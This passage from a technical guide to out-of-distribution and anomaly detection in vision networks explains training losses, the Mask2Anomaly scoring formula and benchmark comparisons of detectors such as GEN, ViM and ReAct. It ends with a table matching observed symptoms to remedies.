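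The score has to match the training loss. If the loss only pushes the softmax output on outliers towards uniform, an outlier pixel with logits (12, 12, 12) minimises it. Entropy and softmax confidence would both flag this pixel, but max-logit and energy could miss it because its max-logit is still 12 and its energy score is 13.1. The energy loss of Liu and colleagues trains the level of the logits directly, so it better suits a detector that will use energy or max-logit.

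Outlier training can fail if the network learns to detect the style of the auxiliary images or, when objects are pasted in, the signs of editing described earlier.

In a mask-based network such as Mask2Former, each predicted region $n$ has a mask value $m_n(x)$ between 0 and 1 at every pixel $x$, and class probabilities $p_n(k)$ that include an option for "no object". Mask2Anomaly, by Rai and colleagues, scores a pixel as

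$$U(x) = 1 - \max_k \sum_n p_n(k)\,m_n(x)$$

where $k$ covers only the known classes and a higher value means more unexpected. A dog gets a high value if no region with a known label covers it. The network doesn't have to divide a fixed total among the known classes at each pixel, as a softmax does. Because the network predicts whole regions, the score map also has fewer isolated false alarms than a pixel-by-pixel method.

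The network can still give an object the wrong label with high confidence. If it puts a statue in a region it labels as a person, $U(x)$ is low across the whole statue. Rai and colleagues therefore also train with outlier objects, so that known classes score high on familiar pixels and low on outliers. This training matters because softmax confidence on an unmodified Mask2Former did very badly on small road obstacles. Their method also replaces the whole segmentation network, so its accuracy on ordinary scenes and its running time need retesting.

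### How the remedies compare

Two recent comparisons cover several of the methods that need no retraining. The table gives averages, in percentages, over the six ImageNet networks tested by Shijo and colleagues and the four tested in *TriScore*. GEN, which appears in both, measures how widely the network spreads its probability and gives small probabilities more weight than ordinary entropy does.

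| Method | What it uses | AUROC, six networks | FPR95, six networks | AUROC, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | logits | 82.1 | 58.3 | 82.3 |
| Max-logit | logits | 81.9 | 54.5 | 82.8 |
| Energy | logits | 80.7 | 56.4 | 80.7 |
| GEN | logits | 85.3 | 50.5 | 86.2 |
| ATLI | logits | 86.9 | 47.8 | – |
| ReAct | reshaped features | 81.6 | 59.5 | 82.1 |
| SCALE | reshaped features | 75.7 | 62.6 | 79.4 |
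| LTS | features and logits | 80.2 | 56.6 | – |
| ViM | features and logits | 86.7 | 52.4 | 85.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | features | – | – | 83.5 |
| TriScore | logits, gradients and altered images | – | – | 82.7 |

Using information beyond the logits doesn't reliably improve detection. GEN, which uses only the logits, scored close to ViM in one comparison and slightly above it in the other. The shaping methods did no better on average than max-logit, although SCALE had the best AUROC on the ResNet-50 in the second comparison. CADRef, which compares an input's features with those typical of its predicted class, had the highest average in the second comparison, 87.1%.

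Both comparisons come from papers that propose their own method, and neither includes networks trained with outliers. On CIFAR-10 and on road scenes, outlier training improves detection much more than any of these formulas, at least when the training outliers resemble the unexpected inputs to be detected.

The next table matches remedies to the symptoms that an inspection of the missed objects can reveal.

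| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Data needed | Running cost | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects have high max-logits but unusual lower logits | The score ignores or misuses the lower logits | GEN, LogitGap or ATLI | None to 100 familiar images; about 1,000 training images for ATLI | Very small | None |
| A few very strong features produce the high logits | Accidental match with a known class | LTS, or removing the most influential features | Validation images to check the setting | Small; a partial backward pass for feature removal | None if the label comes from the original logits |
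| Logits look normal but features don't | The last layer discards the difference | ViM or nearest neighbours | Training features | Moderate for ViM; high for neighbours | None |
| Features also match a known class | The network never learned to tell them apart | Energy fine-tuning or outlier exposure | Varied outliers like those expected in use | None after training | Usually small; measure it |
| Softmax confidence is extreme on nearly all inputs | Training kept enlarging the logits | LogitNorm | The labelled training set | None after training | Can go either way; measure it |
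| Flagged regions are fragments, with many false alarms at borders | The network scores each pixel separately | Mask-based network with outlier training | Segmentation labels and outlier objects | That of the new network | Can go either way; measure it |
| Small deliberate changes to an image defeat the detector | One signal is easy to manipulate | TriScore, for attacks that don't target the detector | Up to 5,000 familiar images | Three forward and three partial backward passes | None |

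If several symptoms appear together, it is best to change one thing at a time on the validation data and recheck each group of missed objects, because a change that helps detect the round grille can make the detector miss the handcart while the average barely changes. The threshold also has to be set again after every change.
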